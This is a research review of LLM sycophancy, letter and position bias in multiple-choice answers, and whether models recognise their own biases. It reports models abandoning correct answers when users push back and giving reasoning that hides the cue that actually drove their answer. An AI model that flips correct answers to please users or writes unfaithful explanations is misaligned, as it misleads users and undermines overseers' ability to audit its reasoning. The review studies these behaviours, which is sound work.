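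Researchers tested the idea by training Mistral 7B on artificial conversations in which the right response to a challenge was to change the answer half the time and keep it the other half. When the examples came from only one task, challenges reduced the model's accuracy more than they had before training. With three tasks, 40 wordings and some ordinary instructions mixed in, the average loss fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. Apologies almost disappeared in every version, including those that changed their answers more often, so an apology is a poor indicator of whether a model will change its answer.

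Zhang and colleagues needed much less data. They trained the GPT models on ten examples and the Llama models on four, all of which showed a model keeping a right answer after the request. After training, the share of right answers that the models changed on BoolQ fell to 0% in all three models they report. So few examples can hardly have taught the models new facts, which supports the view that the models had changed their answers out of habit rather than because they lacked knowledge.

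The accuracies also show that the training made GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to change wrong answers. GPT-3.5 changed about 52% of its wrong answers before the training and about 6% afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 68% to about 2%. Both models had mostly stopped changing their answers, whether right or wrong. Laban and colleagues had warned of this outcome, since a model that never changes its answers never loses accuracy but is useless to someone who has spotted a real mistake.

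### Reasoning models and the rebuttals of 2026

Reasoning before answering reduces the problem in some models but not in others. On BoolQ, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 changed 7.9% of its right answers, compared with 28.5% for DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. But o1-preview did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues gave o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, 134 household tasks in a simulated home. It completed 13 at first, then failed 12 of those after reviewing its work. These tasks take many steps, so the result is weak evidence about a one-word judgement.

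Dunlap and colleagues tested newer models on two physics questions in January 2026, using the indices described earlier. The first question asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp and had three options. The second showed a picture of a steel ball on a string and asked which of five paths the ball would follow when the string broke. The researchers tested every pairing of planted answer and rebuttal ten times, and varied how much GPT-5 and its smaller versions reasoned, from "minimal" to "high".

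The Sycophancy index is 1 if the model always follows the user, and the Stubbornness index is 1 if it always keeps the planted answer. The Stubbornness index was 0 for every model on the ramp question.

| Model | Sycophancy, ramp | Sycophancy, ball | Stubbornness, ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano, high reasoning | at most 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
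| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0 | 0.06 | at most 0.05 |

On the ball question, GPT-4.1 mini wrongly chose "A" all 40 times when asked without a planted answer. Nobody knows whether this was letter bias or a misreading of the picture. Despite this consistent preference, the model followed the user after a rebuttal in all 200 trials, whichever option the user supported, so its change of answer was no sign that it had noticed its error.

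GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did not give in on either question, but it behaved very differently on the two. On the ramp question, its share of best answers rose from 2.5% to 71.7%, because it usually recognised the best answer once that answer was in the conversation. On the ball question, it mostly kept the planted answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 22.5%. With more reasoning, the full GPT-5 no longer held on to the planted answer in this way, but GPT-5 nano still followed every rebuttal on the ball question. Dunlap and colleagues found that models generally gave in most on questions they could not answer well themselves.

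That is mildly encouraging for the sentiment test, since Llama 2 could judge most of the reviews with neutral labels. However, argued rebuttals on two physics questions are weak evidence about a bare request to reconsider. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so these results don't cover the leading models of late 2026. Such behaviour can change quickly. After OpenAI announced work on sycophancy in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried a few questions by hand on an updated GPT-4o and found it more stubborn than the version they had measured.

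Weaker models may be more willing to drop any answer, which could explain both their sycophancy and a result from Li. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their wrong maths solutions 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, which Li calls a paradox. Models that drop more answers overall would also drop more wrong ones. However, Li questioned only wrong solutions, so the results can't confirm this explanation. Willingness to change an answer also wouldn't be enough to produce a correction, because a new answer to an open-ended maths problem isn't necessarily right.

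### From an invitation to a contradiction

These flip rates seem hard to reconcile with the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which models almost never changed a visible answer unless another model disagreed. Much of the difference probably comes from what the second message implies. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, flips much more often when the hint is stronger.

| Second message | Task | GPT-4o's answers changed |
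|---|---|---|
| Permission to change the answer, with no advice | City latitudes | 0.7% |
| "Are you sure?", with an instruction to think and answer again | Yes-or-no questions | About 14% |
| An opposing answer from another model | City latitudes | 83.8% |

The tasks differ, so the middle row can't be compared exactly with the other two, but the order is the same as in FlipFlop, where open disagreement had about twice the effect of a bare question. It also fits the results of Liu and colleagues. All the models they tested improved slightly after a neutral request to verify an answer, while a request to find problems lowered accuracy for some models on some datasets. A model that keeps its answer when asked to reconsider can therefore still abandon it when contradicted.

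The commenter's "double check" falls somewhere between an invitation and a contradiction, but exactly where is unknown. Laban and colleagues included requests to double-check among the 40 wordings they used for training, but none of the five challenges they measured contains one. The BoolQ result is the closest guide for Llama 2 7B, and it suggests that the model would change a substantial minority of its answers, largely regardless of whether they were right.

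Pressure from a user cannot explain every revision. In Tsui's experiments, models also corrected errors after the word "Wait" in their own turn, although that word is itself a cue because it often comes before a correction in written text.

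## Whether a change comes from reflection or from the wording of the second question

A second question can also change the answer just because it is worded differently. Without being asked to reconsider, Llama 2 judged 57.5% of the film reviews correctly when the options were "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and 85.5% when they were labelled (P) and (N). Much of that improvement could therefore appear without any reflection if the second question drops the letters A and B. If it keeps them, the letter bias affects the answer again and may hide a better judgement.

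The fresh-conversation control described earlier, in which the model sees the second question's wording without the earlier exchange, divides the change in accuracy into two parts:

wording effect = accuracy in the fresh conversation − accuracy of the first answers

conversation effect = accuracy of the second answers − accuracy in the fresh conversation

Suppose Llama 2's accuracy rose by 17.5 points, to 75%, after a second question with the labels (P) and (N). The wording effect would be +28 points and the conversation effect −10.5, so the model would have done better without seeing its first answer. The conversation effect combines any reflection with the model's tendency to repeat its first answer and the pressure to change it, so a negative value doesn't rule out reflection. But a rise in accuracy that the wording effect fully explains isn't evidence of reflection, even if it looks like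 successful self-correction.

### A preference for letters and a judgement of content

The wording matters so much because a one-letter answer reflects both the model's judgement of the options and its preference for certain letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied this problem in 20 models, including the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They moved every right answer in the MMLU benchmark to the same letter and measured accuracy again. An older 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

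They then tried to separate the effect of the option letters from that of the options' positions, using GPT-3.5. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of four accuracy figures, one each for the questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. It was 5.5 points with the usual prompt and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the option reduced it to 1.0. The letters therefore mattered more than the positions, as they did for Llama 2 on the film reviews.

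The commenter who proposed the sentiment test suspected that the bias came from multiple-choice tests in the training text, where B is a likely answer. Zheng and colleagues considered a similar explanation, but found that models from one family, trained on the same data, did not favour the same letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training text can't be the whole cause.

Their correction method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

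probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × judgement of the content beside it

The prior is the model's preference for a letter before the content is taken into account. To estimate it, the program repeats the question, moving the contents so that each appears once beside each letter. For example, with two options and the invented logits from earlier, an unfavourable review adds one point to "negative", and B always gets a bonus of three.

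| Options | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Estimated prior | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The prior comes from the geometric mean of each column, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For A this is √(0.119 × 0.018) = 0.046, and for B it is √(0.881 × 0.982) = 0.930. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.047 and 0.953. The content of the review cancels out because each letter has been paired with both "negative" and "positive".

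The program then divides the original probabilities by the prior. With the original options, "negative" gets 0.119 / 0.047 = 2.53 and "positive" gets 0.881 / 0.953 = 0.92. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.73 and 0.27, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". Without the letter bonus, the model would have had exactly the same 0.73 confidence in "negative". The program makes this correction without asking the model to reconsider or needing an answer key.

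PriDe saves computation by estimating the prior on a small sample of questions and reusing the average for the rest. This works only if the prior is similar across questions. Each cell gives the size of the bias in points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | MMLU | School science | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 13.5 (45.8%) | 12.4 (56.5%) | 15.2 (56.5%) |
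| Letters removed | 5.7 (45.0%) | 4.8 (53.7%) | 7.4 (53.5%) |
| Average over rotated options | 3.0 (49.3%) | 1.8 (59.7%) | 1.2 (64.8%) |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | 7.9 (46.4%) | 7.3 (57.5%) | 10.1 (59.5%) |

Removing the letters cut the bias by at least half, but accuracy fell slightly on all three sets. One reason may be the scoring, which compared the probabilities of whole option texts after adjusting for length. This should be less of a problem when the options are single words such as "positive" and "negative". Still, the table shows that a question without letters does not necessarily produce better answers. The large gain on film reviews is specific to a task where the letter caused most of the errors.

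PriDe removed less than half of the bias here. Llama 2 7B chat was one of the few models whose estimated prior matched its actual letter preferences only moderately well.

### Where a small change of wording is enough

When a model is undecided between its two best options, a slight bias toward a letter or position is enough to determine its answer. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe usually changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and that the new answer had typically been among the model's top two. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that judge pairs of responses, where position bias is strongest when the two are close in quality.

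A bias towards one letter should change the answer less often when a review is clearly unfavourable, so Llama 2's errors on the film reviews suggest an unusually strong letter bias, a weak judgement of the reviews' sentiment, or both. The neutral-label logits could help distinguish these explanations. If they strongly favour "negative" on the reviews that Llama 2 first got wrong, the model's judgement was clear and a strong bias towards B overrode it. If they are nearly equal, even a modest bias would have been enough, and any new wording might change the answer again.

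Changing the option labels does not necessarily remove the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the bias was 3.8 points with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. It was still 6.1 points with a standing instruction to consider the options "fairly and without bias", and 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning.

The labels (P) and (N) probably worked for Llama 2 because each is the initial of its own word, so the label alone indicates the sentiment. This also makes any remaining bias hard to measure, since swapping the labels would produce "(P) Negative". Llama 2's lean towards "negative" with these labels could come from a bias towards the letter N or a bias towards negative judgements of reviews.

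Removing answer labels can expose a preference based on the order of the options. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the right answer. With labels, Llama models mostly favoured A, while Gemini models favoured B and C. Without labels, the right answer moved towards the first place across the models. This is only indirect evidence for the sentiment test, because the models wrote questions rather than answered them. But it suggests that if the second question asks whether the review is "positive or negative", half of the trials should say "negative or positive" instead, since one word always comes first.

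Evidence from models that do answer questions is mixed. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the option labels removed, the options shuffled, or both. Removing the labels reduced their measure of uneven choices from 0.0191 to 0.0101, and shuffling reduced it to 0.0033. Doing both reduced it further, to 0.0018, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. A fault in the prompt or the scoring seems at least as likely, since each change alone lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points.

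Judging tasks may be especially sensitive to order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports tests of a model trained to reduce these biases. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that act as judges, the model was consistent in 79.0% of cases when only the labels moved but in 45.5% when only the order changed. On another judging benchmark the two figures were close, at 62.8% and 66.9%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) offers a clearer case with very long lists. Models still preferred early options when the numbering ran backwards, so the numbers could not have caused the preference.

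### Three forms of the second question

The experimenter can keep the letters, use new labels or ask for free text. The same behaviour means something different in each case.

| Second question | The model repeats a wrong "positive" | Mostly wrong answers change | Right and wrong answers change equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" again | The letter bias acted again, or the model stood by its answer | The second judgement was better, with no help from the labels | The request caused the changes |
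| (P) and (N) | The model stood by its answer | The new labels may be enough to explain it | The request caused the changes |
| Free text | The model stood by its answer | The new wording or the room to reason may be enough | The request caused the changes |

Keeping the letters makes correction hardest, because the bonus for B still favours the wrong answer on every unfavourable review. If a model still changed mostly its wrong answers, that would be the best evidence of reflection. If it didn't, the result would show much less, because the model could repeat "(B)" either by making a new biased choice or by sticking to its old one.

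Swapping the words in the second question, so that the options become "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", can separate these two explanations. If the model first answered "(B) Positive" for a review, it will now choose A if it is keeping its verdict and B if it is favouring the letter B. If it chose B every time, its accuracy would rise from 15% to 100% on unfavourable reviews and fall from 100% to zero on favourable ones, so the experimenter needs to report the two halves separately here as well. The swap cannot show whether the model favours B in general or is copying the letter from its first answer. Repeating the swapped question in a fresh conversation would help distinguish the two.

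The labels (P) and (N) are better for testing Freedman's prediction because Llama 2 classified 96% of unfavourable reviews correctly with them in a fresh conversation. If it still answers "(P) Positive" on most of the unfavourable reviews it first got wrong, something in the conversation must be causing the error, most likely its own first answer. A corrected answer is less informative, because a model that ignored the earlier exchange and read the review afresh would also change its answer.

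Asking for free text removes the labels and lets the model write about the review before it decides, so either change could explain a better answer. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that full-text answers to multiple-choice questions are much more stable than letter answers when the options are reordered. To find out which change helped, the experimenter needs one fresh conversation that asks for a single word and another that lets the model reason first. If the answers to the second question are no better than those from the fresh conversation with reasoning, the first answer and the request to reconsider did not help.

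In all three forms, the experimenter can measure the remaining preference by replacing the review with meaningless text. Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's preference this way, by sending it many prompts without content and counting its choices. If a model answers "negative" to the second question 80% of the time when the text is meaningless, that preference is enough to explain a similar rate on real reviews. The experimenter should run the test both with and without an earlier "(B) Positive" in the conversation, since the first answer may change the preference.

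### Reordering the options and taking a vote

Asking the original question again with the options rearranged takes about as much compute as asking the model to reconsider. It does not depend on the model noticing its bias, because a preference for a particular letter or position favours each option in turn and averages out. The new prompt also contains neither the first answer nor any hint that it was wrong.

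Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that averaging over rotated options works. Across 20 models, it raised average accuracy by 4.9 to 7.9 points on the three sets of questions. It also made some right answers wrong. For Llama 2 7B without chat training, it changed 45.6% of the answers on MMLU. Of those changes, 44.1% were from wrong to right, 20.2% were from right to wrong, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

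*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a much smaller test. Chauhan used Claude Sonnet 5 in a system he entered in a competition for answering questions about research papers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was always the last option, so Chauhan could not tell whether the model preferred the letter or the position. He asked each question three times, with the options in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took the majority answer. If all three answers differed, he kept the one from the original order.

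Accuracy rose from 0.840 to 0.920, or from 42 right answers to 46. The vote changed four answers, each by two votes to one, and all four changes were corrections. If the method changed answers for better or worse at random, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so the result could be due to chance. Chauhan had seen two corrections and no right answers made wrong on an earlier set of questions, but he used that set to decide whether to adopt the method, so it does not independently confirm the result. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

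The bias toward D was also smaller than it first appears. After the vote, the system chose D 20 times and made only four mistakes, so D must have been the right answer at least 16 times. The system originally chose D 22 times, which is at most six too many, not the nine or ten that an even spread of right answers would imply. Chauhan writes that all the corrections went in the predicted direction, but if all four had moved away from D, its total would have fallen to 18, not 20.

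Voting has another problem in the sentiment test, which has only two options and therefore only two orders. A strongly biased model answers "(B) Positive" in one order and "(B) Negative" in the other, so the vote is tied. Chauhan's rule would then keep the original answer, leaving every such error in place. Averaging the probabilities breaks the tie. In the invented example, "negative" gets 0.119 in one order and 0.982 in the other, which averages to 0.55. This is enough to select the right answer, but by a much smaller margin than PriDe's 0.73. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, the experimenter can estimate them from repeated answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5.

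Reordering cannot correct the model's judgement of a review it has misread. Asking the model to reconsider could in principle correct both this kind of error and the kind that reordering can correct, which would be a reason to prefer it if it worked.

### How much bias remains in current models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues moved the right answers in MMLU from A to D, much as Zheng and colleagues had done. They report the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy, which would be near zero for a model without letter or position bias.

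| Model | Letter at once | Letter at once, after five worked examples | Letter after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 56.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. Their results for models that must give a letter at once, the condition closest to the sentiment test, only loosely support this. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B. Reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than size did, and DeepSeek V3.2's gap shrank further with its extended thinking mode on. This finding goes against the small poem trial by Papadatos and Freedman, in which reasoning made GPT-4 less consistent, and is based on far more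 questions.

Worked examples, a remedy Papadatos and Freedman recommend among others, had less predictable effects. The examples raised the gap for DeepSeek V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1 points, perhaps because their correct answers were not spread evenly across the answer letters.

By the same measure, Llama 2 had a gap of 85 points on the film reviews, scoring 100% when B was right and 15% when A was. The comparison is rough, because the right letter in that prompt also depended on the sentiment. Even so, a current model with a gap of a few points would make few errors because of a letter, so an experimenter would need many more reviews to find enough of these errors for the proposed test.

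The direction of the remaining bias also differs between models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 chose it most often in Chauhan's system. An experimenter must therefore find a new model's preferred letter first and cannot assume it will be B.

In *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models read 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and picked the more persuasive of two replies shown in random order. The 15 include three Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning. Twelve of the 15 chose the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time, about the range expected by chance with 200 choices. Gemma 27B, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time.

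These figures probably understate the position bias that would appear if the models had to choose a reply by letter. To reduce that bias, Zamani and colleagues had the models rate each reply from 1 to 4 and counted the higher-rated reply as the choice. Even a model that chooses each position half the time could change its verdict on many pairs when the replies swap places.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compares eight reasoning models' answers to 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, first with the five options in their original order and then with them shuffled. For the six stronger models, shuffling changed whether the answer was correct on between 0.5% (GPT-5) and 6.2% (QwQ-32B) of questions. For the two small models it did so on 25% and 30%, but about equally in both directions, so their accuracy hardly changed. In five runs with the order unchanged,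 the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of questions, so much of the change after shuffling was probably random.

The strong models' stability does not show that reasoning removed a bias. When Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, their accuracy fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but he does not report whether they became more sensitive to order. These models answered 93% to 99% of the questions correctly, so they were rarely uncertain between two options. A film review with mixed praise and criticism could leave them much less certain, and the letter attached to an option would then have more influence.

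## Whether the model can tell that it was biased

The commenter who proposed the second question introduced it by asking whether the model can see its own bias. The proposed test, however, measures only whether the answer changes. When a model reconsiders a letter-biased answer, it could do any of these things:

- give a better answer
- recognise that its first answer was wrong
- recognise that the letter B helped to produce its first answer

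A model could improve its answer without recognising either its error or the letter bias that caused it. In an invented conversation, a review calls a film "as gripping as someone else's holiday photos", and the model answers "(B) Positive". The user asks it to read the review again and reply in one word, and it replies "negative". When the user asks whether anything was wrong with the first answer, the model says no, explaining that the first answer reflected the word "gripping" and the new one takes in the whole sentence. If it had instead replied that it was wrong at first because it missed the sarcasm, it would have recognised the error but given a false reason for it.

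An experimenter can use an answer key to check whether a model's answers improve, but it is harder to measure whether the model recognises its errors. An apology alone does not show recognition, since Llama 2 apologised in nearly every conversation in the FlipFlop experiment. A model that recognises its errors should call its first answer wrong more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Likewise, a model that recognises its letter bias should mention the letter more often when the letter decided the answer than when it did not.

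A letter can also lead the model to a right answer. In the example with 1,000 reviews, Llama 2 got 125 favourable reviews right only with the original prompt. It may have chosen those answers because of the letter B, although its lean towards "negative" with the neutral labels could explain some of the 125. A model that could recognise its bias would report it on those reviews too, even though its answers were right.

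The text of the conversation does little to show the model that it was biased, since a single answer of "(B) Positive" is no evidence of a bias towards B. To recognise the bias from a single review, the model would need some information about its own processing when it answered, and the ability to put that information into words.

### Plausible reasons for opposite verdicts

Asking a model to explain its choice did not expose a bias in Papadatos and Freedman's small trial with poems. When they reversed the two comments, GPT-4 changed its decision more often if it reasoned first (27.5% of cases) than if it gave a letter immediately (17.5%).

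The sample was only 20 poems. Since 17.5% of 20 is 3.5, there must have been more than one comparison per poem. The two rates fit 7 and 11 changes in 40 comparisons. A difference of four could easily be due to chance, so the trial is not good evidence that reasoning made GPT-4 less consistent, though it also gives no sign that reasoning helped.

Papadatos and Freedman print an example that is more revealing than the rates. GPT-4 first chose "Comment (A)", saying that its analysis of the poem was more detailed. It described the other comment as positive, noting the phrase "beautiful expression", but less detailed. When the other comment became (A), GPT-4 chose it and gave "beautiful expression" as a reason. It also judged the comments by how uplifting they were instead of how detailed they were. Neither explanation mentions the letters or the order, and someone who read only one would have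 no reason to suspect a bias.

GPT-4 wrote these reasons before its verdict, so it was not simply justifying a letter it had already given, but its preference for (A) may have influenced which reasons it wrote. The two comments were very similar in tone, so it was easy to find an argument for either. Many film reviews contain both praise and criticism, so a model that has to justify "(B) Positive" could often find supporting words in the review.

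### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations were faithful by deliberately biasing the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then followed this pattern on new questions, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern.

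This experiment is similar to the sentiment test because the cause of the bias was unrelated to the content of the options. But these models could have found the cause by looking back at the examples in their prompts. Llama 2's prompt contained no examples that favoured B, so its preference must have come from its training.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated this kind of test with three reasoning models and seven models that were not trained to reason at length. They added a cue to a factual question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Another language model then checked the written reasoning for a statement that the cue had made a difference. Merely repeating the cue did not count.

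| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A planted first answer, then a request to reconsider | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
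| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models named the first three cues much more often than the other models. Their advantage almost disappeared in the last two rows, the only ones with a second question. To check that the reasoning models were not just mentioning every possible influence, Chua and Evans also used a score that penalises false claims of influence. On this score, the reasoning models did better than random naming for every cue except the last two.

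The planted-answer experiment is the closest to the proposed sentiment test. The experimenters put into the model's own turn an answer it would not normally give, then asked it to reconsider. When the model kept that answer, it hardly ever said that the answer's presence had influenced it, so a model may double down without recognising why. But the influence there was the model's apparent first answer, whereas in the sentiment test the model would have to recognise an earlier influence, the letter B, which produced its first answer.

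Asking a model for a fuller explanation may not help. Chua and Evans instructed the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, and the rates did not improve significantly. They suspect that training is partly responsible, because people who rate responses may prefer a confident explanation to one that admits to following a hint. They had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer, only one of which mentioned the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't mention the cue in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the responses. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the systems that companies use in training.

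### How much the rates depend on the measurement

Later studies found very different rates, even for the same model. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an influential hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

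In one hint, Young told the models that they had answered the same question in a previous conversation and had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The hint changed the answer in 650 runs, or about 11%. The models acknowledged its influence in only 35.5% of these runs, the lowest rate for any of the five hints that Young compared. This figure depends heavily on the judge. A different method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three language models, put it at 68.6%. Even 35.5% is well above the 0% to 10% that Chua and Evans found for a planted answer. One likely reason is that Young's hint stated the earlier choice openly, so the models could refer to it as a fact in the question.

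Another of Young's hints is the most relevant here because it was closer to a letter or position bias. It rearranged the options so that a chosen wrong answer was always at (A), without adding any text. The answer changed to that option in only 186 cases, about 3% of the runs. Chua and Evans found that answers change 1% to 5% of the time because of random variation and small differences in the prompt, so many of the 186 may have had nothing to do with the letter. Young left this hint out of the comparison, so there is no usable rate for it. The reasons included the small number of cases and the lack of added text for the keyword search to find.

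The result also depends on which part of the response an experimenter reads. A keyword search found signs of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence internally and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and often contains no reasons. Either way, an experimenter who reads only the reply to the second question could miss something that the model states only in its reasoning.

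A model may also be less likely to report an influence that helped it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If letter bias followed the same pattern, a model would be least likely to report it on the favourable reviews, where B was the right answer.

Models can also fail to report influences inside their own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether a model would follow, and then disclose, a reason inserted into its reasoning for leaving out an expected item. One inserted passage recommended avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. As the title indicates, such passages affected the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them.

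All of these influences were visible in the text or its arrangement, so the models could in principle have mentioned them. A preference for B stored in a model's weights should be harder to report. However, most of the studies counted how often a model mentioned the cue without being asked about it. Models might report the influence of the letter more often if asked about it directly, but the question would also suggest the answer.

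### Labelling its own response as biased

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, asked models whether their previous response was biased. To test for gender bias, they had three small models describe a person practising a profession, and counted a response as biased if it used "he" or "she" unnecessarily, for example by calling an unnamed nurse "she". They selected 1,000 biased responses and 1,000 unbiased ones, 300 of which were about public figures, for whom a gendered pronoun was appropriate.

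Each model then had to choose between "a" for biased and "b" for unbiased, with no explanation. The researchers tried three wordings of this question, and in a fourth they asked for a probability for each option. In the table, the first figure is the share of biased responses that the model labelled biased, and the figure in brackets is the share of unbiased responses that it labelled biased.

| What the model had to check | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
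|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response was gender biased | 77.0% (5.7%) | 24.7% (0.1%) | 34.2% (49.5%) |
| Whether it was gender unbiased | 46.6% (1.1%) | 44.2% (0.6%) | 38.3% (51.2%) |
| Whether it was biased or unbiased | 50.4% (1.5%) | 34.0% (0.1%) | 34.9% (46.0%) |
| How probable each label was | 9.6% (0.1%) | 24.7% (0.4%) | 17.8% (11.1%) |

GPT-4o-mini's 77.0%, the result emphasised in the paper, shows that a model can sometimes identify bias in a response presented as its own. But the rate fell to 46.6% when the question used "unbiased" instead of "biased", with the same two options. In a similar experiment on political bias, GPT-4o-mini identified all the partisan responses with one wording and only 1% with another. On gender bias, Llama 3.2 3B did worse than guessing with three of the four wordings.

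This kind of gender bias is also much easier to find than letter bias, because it is visible in the text. If a response calls an unnamed nurse "she", a model can label it correctly from the pronoun, without knowing anything about its own processing. A biased "(B) Positive" contains no such sign. The researchers also seem to have pooled the responses of all three models, in which case much of what a model judged as its "previous response" came from another model. Good results on this task would therefore reflect an ability to detect gender bias in a text, whoever wrote it.

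Some of the failures were disagreements about what counts as bias. Gemini defended calling a flight attendant "she" by arguing that language mirrors reality. A model could hardly use that argument to defend a preference for the letter B, so it would have less reason to excuse such a preference if it detected one.

The question's format is also a problem for the sentiment test because "unbiased" was always option "b". If asked the same question, a model that prefers the letter B would say it was unbiased because of that preference. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to swap the two labels in half of the trials or ask the model to answer with a word instead of a letter.

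### Whether models have access to their own processing

Researchers who study introspection test whether a model can report facts about itself that it could not work out from the text in front of it. The strongest evidence that it can comes from experiments on self-prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. If behaviour were the only source of information, the two should have done about equally well, so the first model seems to have had other information about itself.

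In the sentiment test, a model with this ability might predict, in a new conversation, that it would choose "(B) Positive" for an unfavourable review. However, Chua and Evans note that models are usually bad at predicting their own behaviour without additional training. The commenter's second question involves no such training, so Llama 2 would have to recognise its bias with whatever ability it already had.

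Song and colleagues (2025) obtained a less favourable result on a subject closer to letter bias. They compared models' explicit judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Letter bias is also a matter of probabilities, a prior preference for one token over another. If a model cannot report the probability it assigns to a whole sentence, it probably cannot report the extra probability it gives the letter B either.

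There is better evidence that models can predict, to some extent, whether they will answer a question correctly, from work by Kadavath and colleagues that Young cites. This ability could help a model detect that its first answer was doubtful, but not explain why. It may not help much with bias, since Vo and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was a poor sign of whether its answer was biased.

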